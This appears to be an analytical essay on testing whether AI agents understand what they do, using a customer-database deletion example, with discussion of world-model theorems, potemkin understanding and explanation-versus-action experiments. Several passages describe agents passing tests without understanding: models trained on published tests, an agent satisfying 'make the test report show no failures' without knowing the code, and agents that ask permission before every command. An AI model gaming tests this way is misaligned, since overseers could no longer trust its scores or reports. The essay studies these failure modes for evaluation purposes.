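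The three researchers have not yet built the benchmark, and their example scores are only illustrations. They expect agents with equal task success to have different profiles, and they expect these differences to predict failures in deployment, but neither prediction has been tested.

They also describe the measures as "leaving the question of understanding open", since such evidence concerns what an agent does over a run. This caution is justified even for functional understanding. An agent could understand the schema completely and still score low on continuity because its harness discards old messages, or it could keep careful notes on a schema it has misread. Context sensitivity is the measure most directly related to the structure, because its perturbation can change the schema alone.

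### Six criteria for the customer database

The accounts and the profile together suggest six criteria. The tester works on a copy of the customer database and knows the right answer in each case.

| Criterion | Test | Result that counts against understanding | Cheapest way to pass without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of consequences | Before anything runs, ask how many rows each table will lose. | The agent counts the customers and leaves out the invoices. | Run the deletion in a transaction, count the rows, then undo it. |
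| Stability under renaming | Rename `invoices` to `newsletter_clicks` and keep every link. | The agent stops predicting that those rows will go. | Give the same answer for every schema. |
| Sensitivity to real change | Change the invoices key from CASCADE to RESTRICT and keep every name. | The agent still predicts that the invoices will go. | Look for the word CASCADE next to each table. |
| Repair after failure | Run the deletion, add new orders, then ask the agent to recover the lost records from last night's backup. | The agent restores the whole backup and wipes out the new orders. | Try commands until the error messages stop. |
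| Knowledge of one's own gaps | Cut the schema off before the invoices table and ask what the deletion will remove. | The agent gives a complete list with full confidence. | Express doubt about every answer. |
| Use of the model in action | In a fresh run with no quiz, say "remove inactive customers". | An agent that predicted the cascade when asked now runs the deletion without mentioning it. | Ask permission before every command. |

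Most strategies for passing these tests without understanding fail once the tester adds a paired case that requires a different response. An agent that gives the same answer for every schema passes the renaming test, but its answer will be wrong when the tester changes the foreign key to RESTRICT. An agent that doubts everything does well on the incomplete schema but fails on the complete one. An agent that asks permission before every command will also ask before deleting a table of temporary test data, when it doesn't need to. For the prediction test, the tester can withhold write access so that the agent can't run the deletion, see the result and undo it. Rehearsing a deletion this way is good practice for a working agent, but it shows only that the agent can read the result, not that it can predict it.

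The keyword search is harder to detect. Suppose deleting a customer still deletes their orders, but the foreign key on invoices now blocks deletion, and at least one inactive customer has an invoice. An agent that matches keywords will say that the orders will be deleted and the invoices will stay. But PostgreSQL rejects the whole command, so the orders stay too. To predict this, the agent has to combine the two deletion rules.

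Some failures on the six tests are stronger evidence against understanding than others. If an agent's prediction changes when only a name has changed, the agent was relying on the name, which is strong evidence that it doesn't grasp the links. A failed repair is weaker evidence, because the agent may know what depends on what and still not know the backup tool. If an agent predicts that a deletion will cascade and then runs it anyway, the tester needs to compare what the agent says with what it does over many tasks.

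### How much is enough

Understanding comes in degrees, so a pass mark can seem arbitrary. Wei gives the example of explaining why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps it there understands well enough for a classroom. An astrophysics seminar would apply a stricter standard, but the child's understanding would be the same.

Wei builds a logic with such standards in it. In earlier work that this logic extends, knowing why something is so takes one explanation, and understanding why takes a second, higher-order one:

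$$\exists t_1 \exists t_2\; K_i\,(t_2 : (t_1 : \varphi))$$

Suppose agent $i$ knows that $t_2$ explains why $t_1$ explains $\varphi$. Here $\varphi$ is the disappearance of the invoices, $t_1$ is the deletion of the customers, and $t_2$ is the cascading key that makes deleting a customer delete its invoices. An agent that has noticed invoices disappearing after deletions may know $t_1$ but not $t_2$, in which case it couldn't say what would happen if the key changed. The new logic adds further levels above this one, and a formula for one agent understanding why $\varphi$ better than another. Each comparison concerns a particular $\varphi$, so one agent could understand cascades better than another but permissions worse.

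A company still has to decide what level it needs. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define a pass mark with two thresholds. They represent a subject by a set of questions, a probability distribution $\Delta$ over them, and a score $S$ from 0 to 1 for each answer. A score of 0 marks an answer as ridiculous. A system understands the subject if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Delta}\,[S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q))] \geq PG \quad\text{and}\quad P_{q \sim \Delta}\,(S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q)) = 0) \leq RID$$

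$PG$ is a passing grade, such as 0.7. $RID$ is the highest tolerable rate of ridiculous answers, which is very small. "I don't know" is a possible answer, and its score depends on the question. The score might be zero for 1 + 1 and high for a famous unsolved problem.

Two thresholds suit agents because a good average can hide a rare disaster. If the company wants a 95 percent chance of no ridiculous answer in 100 questions, $RID$ has to be about 0.0005. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of questions, since an agent at exactly that rate has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 6,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer ($0.9995^{6000} \approx 0.05$). Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose reducing the number of questions by asking for explanations, because a good explanation of one answer implies answers to many similar questions. This reduction depends on the agent following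 its own explanation when it acts.

### Training for the test, and human lapses

Developers can train a model on any fixed test, sometimes without meaning to. Keller and Eisenmann describe how this affected research on whether models can reason about what people believe. GPT-4 matched people on published false-belief tests, but its training data probably included those tests. When other researchers wrote a new set, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on all the new tasks. On a harder test, about what one character thinks another believes, large models passed the original version but sometimes failed reworded versions.

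Databases offer a partial remedy, since a program can generate a new schema for every trial and compute the right answer. A developer could still train the agent on millions of schemas from the same generator. If the agent could then handle any new schema from that generator, it would have learned how foreign keys work, but its knowledge might still be narrow. For example, if the generator never produced a trigger, a stored instruction that the database runs when a row changes, the agent's scores would not show whether it understands triggers.

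Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that looking inside a system adds nothing to what its answers show. That may be defensible as a definition of understanding, but a tester sees only a sample of the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that any test might contain subtle correlations that let a very large model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. Evidence about how an agent reaches its predictions would help a tester judge whether the agent will also predict correctly on schemas outside the sample.

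People would also fail some of these tests, so it would be unfair to demand a perfect record from an agent. Experienced engineers sometimes delete the wrong rows, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that human thinking relies heavily on shortcuts. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the allowed rate of ridiculous answers above zero because people still credit each other with understanding after an occasional lapse.

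The same score can support different conclusions about an engineer and an agent. Mitchell and Krakauer note that psychological tests rely on assumptions about human cognition that may not hold for language models. An engineer who explains a cascade correctly will almost certainly still explain it correctly after someone renames the table, so an interviewer doesn't need to check this, but someone testing an agent does.

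## The proof that a capable general agent must encode a model of its environment

Testing an agent on a sample of schemas does not establish what it would do on the next one. A mathematical proof published in 2025 supports a more general conclusion, that any agent with a certain range of abilities must have a world model. This seems to conflict with a view that the roboticist Rodney Brooks made famous in 1991, that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model of the world.

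### The world as its own model

Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them from layers that each connected perception directly to action, with no central map. The robots kept sensing their surroundings instead, an approach he summarized as "the world is its own best model", as quoted in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026). The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) quotes his view that only the observer "imputes a central representation" to such a robot. According to the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, he later remarked that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, found the approach promising for fully intelligent agents,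 though not for conscious ones.

The idea suits software agents rather well. Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases were good places to study agents, and cheaper than robots. An agent connected to a database can reread the schema whenever it needs to and test a deletion in a transaction before committing it. It might do a lot of useful work this way without predicting anything.

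### What the theorem assumes

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, set out to prove that flexible, goal-directed behaviour requires a world model. (A later version, with Bellot as a fourth author, is titled *General agents contain world models*.) They assume an environment with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent sees the full state at every step. The probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. Some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other. This last condition excludes irreversible steps such as emailing a customer, since the agent can't get back to a state in which the customer has heard nothing.

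The agent's goals consist of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state now, on the next step or eventually. A goal can also include a choice between sequences of sub-goals. The paper's example is a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which gives two sequences of three sub-goals each. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

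The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal $g$ up to depth $n$, it has to satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } g) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } g)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible policy reaches a goal 60 percent of the time, the agent must reach it at least 54 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

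$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a `sync` command moves a pending record to "sent" with probability $P$ and otherwise to "error", and the agent can always reset the record to "pending". The agent's goal is either to press A first and then have at most $k$ of the next $m$ syncs succeed, or to press B first and then have more than $k$ succeed. Its first action commits it to one branch before it runs any syncs.

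Let $P$ be 0.5 and $m$ be 250. If $k$ is 50, a competent agent presses B, because more than 50 syncs will almost certainly succeed. If $k$ is 200, it presses A. The best policy switches from B to A at the median number of successes, which is 125 here. An outsider can therefore test the agent with $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, note the value $k^*$ at which it first presses A, and estimate $P$ as $k^*/m$. The outsider needs only the agent's first action in each test, so nobody has to run the syncs. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

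An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the competence condition limits how far off it can be. Let $X$ be the number of syncs that succeed. The agent pressed A at $k^*$ and B at $k^*-1$, so

$$\Pr(X \leq k^*) \geq (1-\delta)\Pr(X > k^*), \qquad \Pr(X \geq k^*) \geq (1-\delta)\Pr(X < k^*)$$

The two probabilities in each inequality add up to one, which means that $\Pr(X \leq k^*)$ and $\Pr(X \geq k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. So $k^*$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. The mean of $X$ is $mP$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$. By a standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance of landing $t$ or more standard deviations to one side of the mean is at most $1/(1+t^2)$. Putting these together gives $t^2 \leq 1/(1-\delta)$, or

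$$|k^* - mP| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{mP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

Each sync uses two sub-goals, one for running the command on a pending record and one for its outcome, and pressing the button uses one more, so the depth for $m$ syncs is $n = 2m+1$. Dividing by $m$ and substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ gives the theorem's bound.

### Why frequent failure doesn't hide the model

For a transition with $P = 0.5$, the bound works out as follows.

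| Goal depth $n$ | Largest error if $\delta = 0.1$ | Largest error if $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The first row contains no information, since an estimate of 0.5 for any probability can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But at depth 501, even an agent that reaches its goals only a tenth as often as it could must encode the probability to within 0.10.

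Comparing short goals with long ones explains this surprising result. With ten syncs and $k = 4$, "at most four" has a probability of 0.38 and "more than four" a probability of 0.62. An agent that picks the worse branch still does more than half as well as the best policy, so its choice reveals little. With 250 syncs and $k = 100$, which is the same proportion, "at most 100" has a probability of about 0.001. An agent that chose it would succeed about a thousandth as often as the best policy, which is too rarely even for a $\delta$ of 0.9. The agent can get most of what comes after the first choice wrong, but it can't make that choice as if $P$ were far from its true value.

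Deletions in a database are usually deterministic, so $P$ is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero at any depth above 1. This result about cascades is weaker than it looks, because for deterministic structures the competence condition assumes most of what the theorem concludes. One branch of the either-or goal is impossible, and any $\delta$ below 1 already excludes an agent that ever picks an impossible branch when the other would work.

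### What the experiment found

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. At every depth and training length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing.

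The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it only fell from 0.171 to 0.155, because those agents knew little about the environment and deeper goals couldn't reveal what they hadn't learned.

Each of these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model already known to be there. It doesn't show that agents designed without a model acquire one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides evidence on that question by studying model-free agents, which learn how much reward each action will eventually bring and have no component for predicting the next state. Its method accurately recovered the environment's dynamics from these learned values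 in several test environments, although the agents' goals fell well short of what its theory required. The method needs access to the learned values, which an agent's actions alone don't supply.

### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem in the 2025 paper concerns agents whose goals must all come true on the next step. These agents only need to know which action is best. If one retry command works more often than another, the agent should choose it whether the success rates are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.7. To prove this in general, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so watching an optimal agent can't rule out any value of $P$ between 0 and 1.

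Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, ran into a similar problem. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically, which is also true of a device that does the same thing in every state. Likewise, an agent that answers each instruction with the obvious next command may not need a world model.

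### Randomised agents and hidden states

Language model agents break two of the theorem's assumptions. The software around the model usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the agent sees only part of the environment's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

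For randomised agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B can do at least half as well as the best policy on every either-or goal, and its choices reveal nothing. So the result no longer covers agents that usually fail. Below that limit, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

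With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 250 syncs, this comes to 0.046, compared with 0.033 for a deterministic agent.

The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes still defines the goals by the true state, although the agent can't see it. After pressing A or B, an agent can act at random and do as well as any other policy, because there is no time limit and it will eventually return to the pending record. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. Only the first choice requires any knowledge of $P$, and Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. An instruction to make the test report show no failures is a goal about an observation, and an agent could satisfy it while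 knowing little about the code.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise shows that an agent can sometimes make good decisions without working out the hidden state. For example, it doesn't need to know whether a customer has three recent invoices or three hundred if one recent invoice is enough to rule out the deletion.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a different result about hidden states and memory. The agent bets on whether a given outcome will follow a given sequence of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with high confidence. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must often lose one of the two bets. For instance, two runs might both end with the message "query successful", although in one of them the agent deleted customer 4471 ten steps earlier.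 Nayebi assumes only that the agent bets well on average, which is much more realistic than a guarantee for every goal. But the result covers only distinctions that the bets test, so if no bet depends on customer 4471, the agent can forget the deletion and still bet just as well.

### From a recoverable model to understanding

Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it or knows the environment in any deeper sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an earlier theorem on causal models also leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. In the 2025 proof, the outsider's algorithm produces the predictions, so Brooks could reply that an observer is once again attributing a model to a system that doesn't use one.

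An accurate model of the environment can be recovered even from a lookup table like Block's, which predicts nothing. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 250 attempts, each combination has 251 values of $k$, which makes about 500,000 either-or goals. A table could list the right first action for every goal, together with directions for getting back to each state, and the algorithm would extract an accurate model from it. The theorem's full competence condition covers far more goals, because their number grows doubly exponentially with depth, according to Cifuentes. No real table could hold them all, just as none could hold all of Block's conversations.

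Defenders of the theorem can also reply that the agent could not behave this way without having the information in it. Imagine two environments that are identical except that `sync` succeeds 30 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. An agent with no information about which environment it is in would switch from B to A at the same $k$ in both, and on long goals it would fail badly in at least one. This reply seems right, and it also shows when Brooks's strategy stops working. His robots could keep looking, but the either-or goals force the agent to commit before there is anything to see. An agent about to email ten thousand customers is in the same position, though one that can rehearse a deletion and undo it rarely is.

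The reply shows that the agent has the information, but not that the agent would use it on a different kind of task. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes that success on the theorem's goals is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities, and that a policy optimal for a single reward may contain only part of the information about its environment. The either-or goals are in effect questions about $P$, which the agent answers by pressing a button. Cifuentes shows that even simpler questions are enough, such as a choice between having the next $r$ syncs all succeed and having the next $s$ all fail. An agent could answer every question correctly and still ignore $P$ when somebody asks it to clear a backlog of records. An agent competent at all goals up to depth $n$ would handle the backlog too if it were one of those goals, but a tester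 who has checked only the either-or questions doesn't know whether the agent is competent at the rest.

Nobody has shown that a language model agent meets the condition across anything like the full range of goals. Checking would be hard because the condition compares the agent with the best possible policy, and a tester who can calculate that policy's success rate must already know the environment well. An agent may also fail the condition despite knowing the environment. For example, it may know how often `sync` works and still get the arithmetic of 250 attempts wrong. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss such knowledge. They also accept that it might be found by looking inside the model, as researchers have done with board positions in game-playing models.

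Rare transitions are a more practical worry. Suppose `sync` corrupts a record once in a thousand runs. Over 250 runs, the probability of no corruption is 0.78, so a perfect agent would bet on "none", exactly as it would if corruption were impossible, and the algorithm would estimate the probability of corruption as zero. The agent's choices would begin to differ only at 693 runs, a goal depth of 1,387. An error of 0.001 is tiny by the theorem's measure, but the missing transition may be the one the data's owner cares about most.

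The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it doesn't cover an agent whose administrator changes CASCADE to RESTRICT. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem, from 2024, is closer to that case because it shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment, because transition probabilities generally don't reveal which of two things that change together depends on the other. An agent lacks this causal knowledge if it knows that its deletions remove invoices but not that the foreign key is the reason.

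## Tests that compare what models say with what they do

The simplest way to test whether an agent knows why its deletions remove invoices is to ask it. Most people would accept a good answer from a database engineer as proof of understanding. Two studies suggest that a good answer from a language model is much weaker evidence, because models can explain something correctly and then fail to act on the explanation, or act well but give a wrong explanation.

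### Why a short exam works for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue that we can trust an exam that covers only a tiny part of its subject because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

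Their formal version starts with the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of strings such that, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

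$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A person who gets every keystone question right must therefore have the concept right.

Suppose people misunderstand the concept of a row that disappears when someone tries to delete a customer in only three ways, and a tester asks about two rows in different databases. One is an order line with a cascading key to an order, which has a cascading key to the customer. The other is an invoice whose key to the customer is set to RESTRICT.

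| Interpretation | Order line | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | Disappears | Stays |
| Human error: only the customer row disappears | Stays | Stays |
| Human error: cascades stop after one step | Stays | Stays |
| Human error: every linked row disappears, whatever the key | Disappears | Disappears |
| Not a human error: rows disappear if the table's name sounds like part of an order | Disappears | Stays |

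These two questions are a keystone set for people, since anyone who makes one of the human errors will answer at least one of them wrong. The interpretation in the last row leads to the right answer on both. But in the company's real database, where deletion cascades to the invoices, that interpretation would lead to the wrong prediction that the invoices stay.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them. A system has it when its interpretation matches $f^*$ on a whole keystone set but differs from $f^*$ elsewhere. Keystone questions are a valid test of models if $F_l$, the set of interpretations that language models can have, equals $F_h$ or lies inside it. Without this assumption, a model that passes an exam should still do well on more questions of the same kind, but we can't infer from its score how it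 will do on other tasks, such as running a deletion after answering a quiz about one.

Even for people, we need evidence to tell whether a question is a keystone, because some students memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before crediting them with understanding it.

### Defining a concept and using it

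To measure how common potemkins are, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions correct. The models were Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL.

The models then had to use the concepts. In classification, they labelled an example as an instance of the concept or not. In generation, they wrote an instance that met extra constraints, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". In editing, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. The potemkin rate is the failure rate on these tasks for concepts the model had defined correctly.

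| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Lowest and highest potemkin rate among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 to 0.52 |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, which breaks that rule.

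The first two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled the error rate there. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so its doubled rate is 1, while a perfect record is 0. A doubled rate of 0.55 means that the models got about 28 questions in 100 wrong.

Critics object that doubling makes the failures look worse than they are. The adjustment does have a sensible meaning. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, half its guesses will be wrong, so twice the error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. But models may not divide questions so neatly, and a reader who takes 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will be misled. Classification looks like the models' worst task in the scaled figures, although they made fewer errors on it than on the other two. The objection doesn't affect generation and editing, where the researchers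 did no doubling and the models still failed 40 percent of the time. (A copy of the conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but it lists the same seven model rates, which average 0.55.)

### Would people have passed?

The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They judge qualitatively that the tasks are not too hard for people, and they print selected errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. The lay summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* says that anyone with true understanding would find such tasks easy, without citing a test. Weak comparisons with people are common in this field. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* reviewed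 113 comparisons with people and found shortcomings in how researchers had collected them.

People who understand a concept might well fail some of the tasks that test it. For example, a generation task in game theory could ask for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where no player can do better without another doing worse). Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task, but each model had at most nine, and a missed constraint counted the same as a misunderstood concept.

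The questions about psychological biases had a different weakness, because a majority vote decided the right answers. Three psychologists judged whether each of 40 Reddit posts showed a given bias. The posts came from a forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist was marked wrong. Failure rates for classification were highest in this domain, from 0.62 to 0.82. Yet Claude 3.5, at 0.62, made no errors when it wrote examples of the same biases or edited posts to add or remove them. This suggests that some of the classification failures came from debatable posts.

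Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether a stricter keystone would help by requiring a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then counted a concept as understood if the model got ten further classification questions right. The extra requirement produced only modest gains. However, ten out of ten is a strict test, since a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each question right would pass only about 35 percent of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

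The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and searches up to October 2026 found no rerun on 2026 models, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how current agents would score. They do show that a model can define a concept almost perfectly but often fail to use it, so testers can't assume that a newer model is free of the problem.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, or because it has conflicting ideas. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. Nobody had to grade the answers, since the researchers only needed to check whether each model's classification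 matched what it had been asked to write.

The doubled rate of disagreement ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. It averaged 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11 percent of the time. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a similar gap in earlier systems. A study presented in Vienna in May 2024 found that GPT-4 and other models could generate content without understanding it.

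Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as incorrect understanding. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which often rejected their own examples, better than it fits Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL had the highest failure rates on classification and generation but contradicted itself only about 6 or 7 percent of the time, so many of its failures may have come from consistent misunderstandings or from the extra constraints.

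The researchers also developed an automated procedure that works for any subject with a question bank. They took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects. When a model answered one correctly, they had it do the following:

1. Write five new questions that test the same concept.
2. Answer each new question.
3. Write a second version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
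4. Grade both versions in separate queries, without being told which was which.

A model that understands the concept should accept its own answers and reject the versions with errors. The models did the opposite about 31 percent of the time, which gives a score of 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both count as misunderstanding. If it accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure misses the error. The bound applies to the share of bad verdicts, so the result doesn't mean "at least 62 percent".

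Some of those verdicts may also reflect strict grading instructions rather than misunderstanding. Models were told to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, which could lead them to reject a good answer over a small flaw. The two measures of self-agreement also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate on the automated procedure, 0.36, but the second-highest rate of disagreement about its own examples. The model o3-mini almost never disagreed about its examples, yet scored 0.66 on the automated procedure. A single number doesn't seem able to summarise a model's coherence across tasks.

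### Right actions with wrong explanations

All of these tasks compare one piece of a model's writing with another. An agent's actions also have effects outside the text, and those effects can show whether its explanation was right. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compares explanations with effects in experiments run between December 2025 and January 2026, mainly using Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model read measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting performance, chose a change and saw the result.

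In one experiment, the model had ten rounds to speed up each of ten small numerical programs. It could choose from 12 kinds of hint to the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. Chacón Sartori ran each configuration 20 times to reduce noise. The model received only indirect signs of what the processor was doing, such as how often data was missing from the cache, the processor's fast memory.

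In the other, it tuned the hyperparameters (the settings that control training) of a small image-recognition network. It had 24 possible changes and ten rounds, with direct feedback on whether the network's errors were falling and training was stable.

Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the outcome, and an explanation as grounded if the measurements changed as the hypothesis implied.

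| | Compiler hints | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Grounded explanations | 41% | 90% |
| Difference | +31 points | −30 points |

For one of the programs, the model proposed reducing cache misses by having the processor handle several numbers at once. The program ran at most 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so something else had caused the improvement. In the third round of tuning, the model correctly identified that switching to a different training method had made training unstable. It responded by limiting the size of each update, but the network's error on held-out data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

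### How far the numbers can be trusted

The difference between +31 and −30 is 61 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 33 to 91. Even 33 points would be a large difference, but the interval reflects only chance variation within these two experiments. The tuning experiment appears to have been very small. Chacón Sartori describes one network and ten rounds. If there were no others, the model's actions succeeded in six rounds and its explanations in nine.

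The compiler result also has problems. If any speed-up counts as a success, a hint that does nothing could succeed about half the time through noise, so the 72 percent success rate should be compared with the rate for randomly chosen hints, which Chacón Sartori doesn't report. In an appendix, he varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, and the average success rate of its actions never rose above 33.3 percent. He doesn't explain why this is so far below 72 percent. If 33 percent of actions succeeded and 41 percent of explanations were grounded, the gap would be reversed, though explanations may also have been grounded less often in those runs.

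He acknowledges that his test of an explanation is also fairly weak. A measurement can move in the predicted direction for some other reason, or a correct mechanism can be too fine for the measurements to detect. He estimates the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 points on each rate.

Chacón Sartori suggests that the results differ because of what the model could observe. With poor measurements, it falls back on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work even when its account of them is wrong. When the measurements are good, it can see what has gone wrong but still has to choose a remedy. This is plausible, but compilers and neural networks also differ in how many options the model had and in how much reliable advice has been written about them. He did not vary measurement quality within one domain, but proposes doing so by adding noise to the tuning data. He also predicts that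 optimising database queries, where the agent can observe a moderate amount, would produce a gap between the other two in size. One author's study of two domains is too little to generalise from, but he has published his code and data, so others can test the prediction.

### Knowing-that, knowing-how and what guides the action

Chacón Sartori describes the results using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how. Knowing-that is knowledge of facts, for example that a foreign key cascades. Knowing-how is the ability to do something, such as removing customers without losing invoices. On his reading, the model had only knowing-how in the compiler experiment and only knowing-that in the tuning experiment.

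I find the second half of this less convincing. The model knew that training had become unstable and why, but it didn't know that limiting the updates would fail to fix it. Because it lacked that fact, its knowing-that was incomplete too. Similarly, an agent that correctly traces a failed deletion to a RESTRICT key may not know which repair is safe. Chacón Sartori replies that an engineer who can diagnose a fault but not repair it knows where her competence ends, whereas the model recommends a remedy with the same confidence either way. That difference would be important, but his two success rates don't measure confidence.

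He proposes three requirements for understanding. The system's reasoning must be consistent (coherence), its explanations must match real causes and effects (grounding), and its actions must result from its explanations (basing). The basing requirement comes from the theory of knowledge, where many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they believe it because of their evidence. A student who ignores the teacher's sound explanation and guesses the right answer doesn't know it.

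Suppose an agent writes that deleting the inactive customers would destroy invoices that the company must keep, and then proposes closing the accounts instead. It meets the basing requirement if it made the proposal because of what it wrote, but not if it has learned to propose closing accounts whenever anyone mentions deletion and would have done so whatever explanation it gave.

Neither experiment directly tests whether agents base their actions on their explanations. Chacón Sartori infers that basing is missing because actions and explanations succeed at different rates. But an agent could act on its explanation every time and still fail because the explanation left something out, or it could get both right every time with no connection between them. A better test would change only the explanation. For example, a tester could give the agent an incomplete schema, wait for it to write that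 the invoices probably cascade, and change this to say that they probably block deletion. If the agent then does what it would have done without the change, in a case where the change should matter, its explanation isn't guiding its action.

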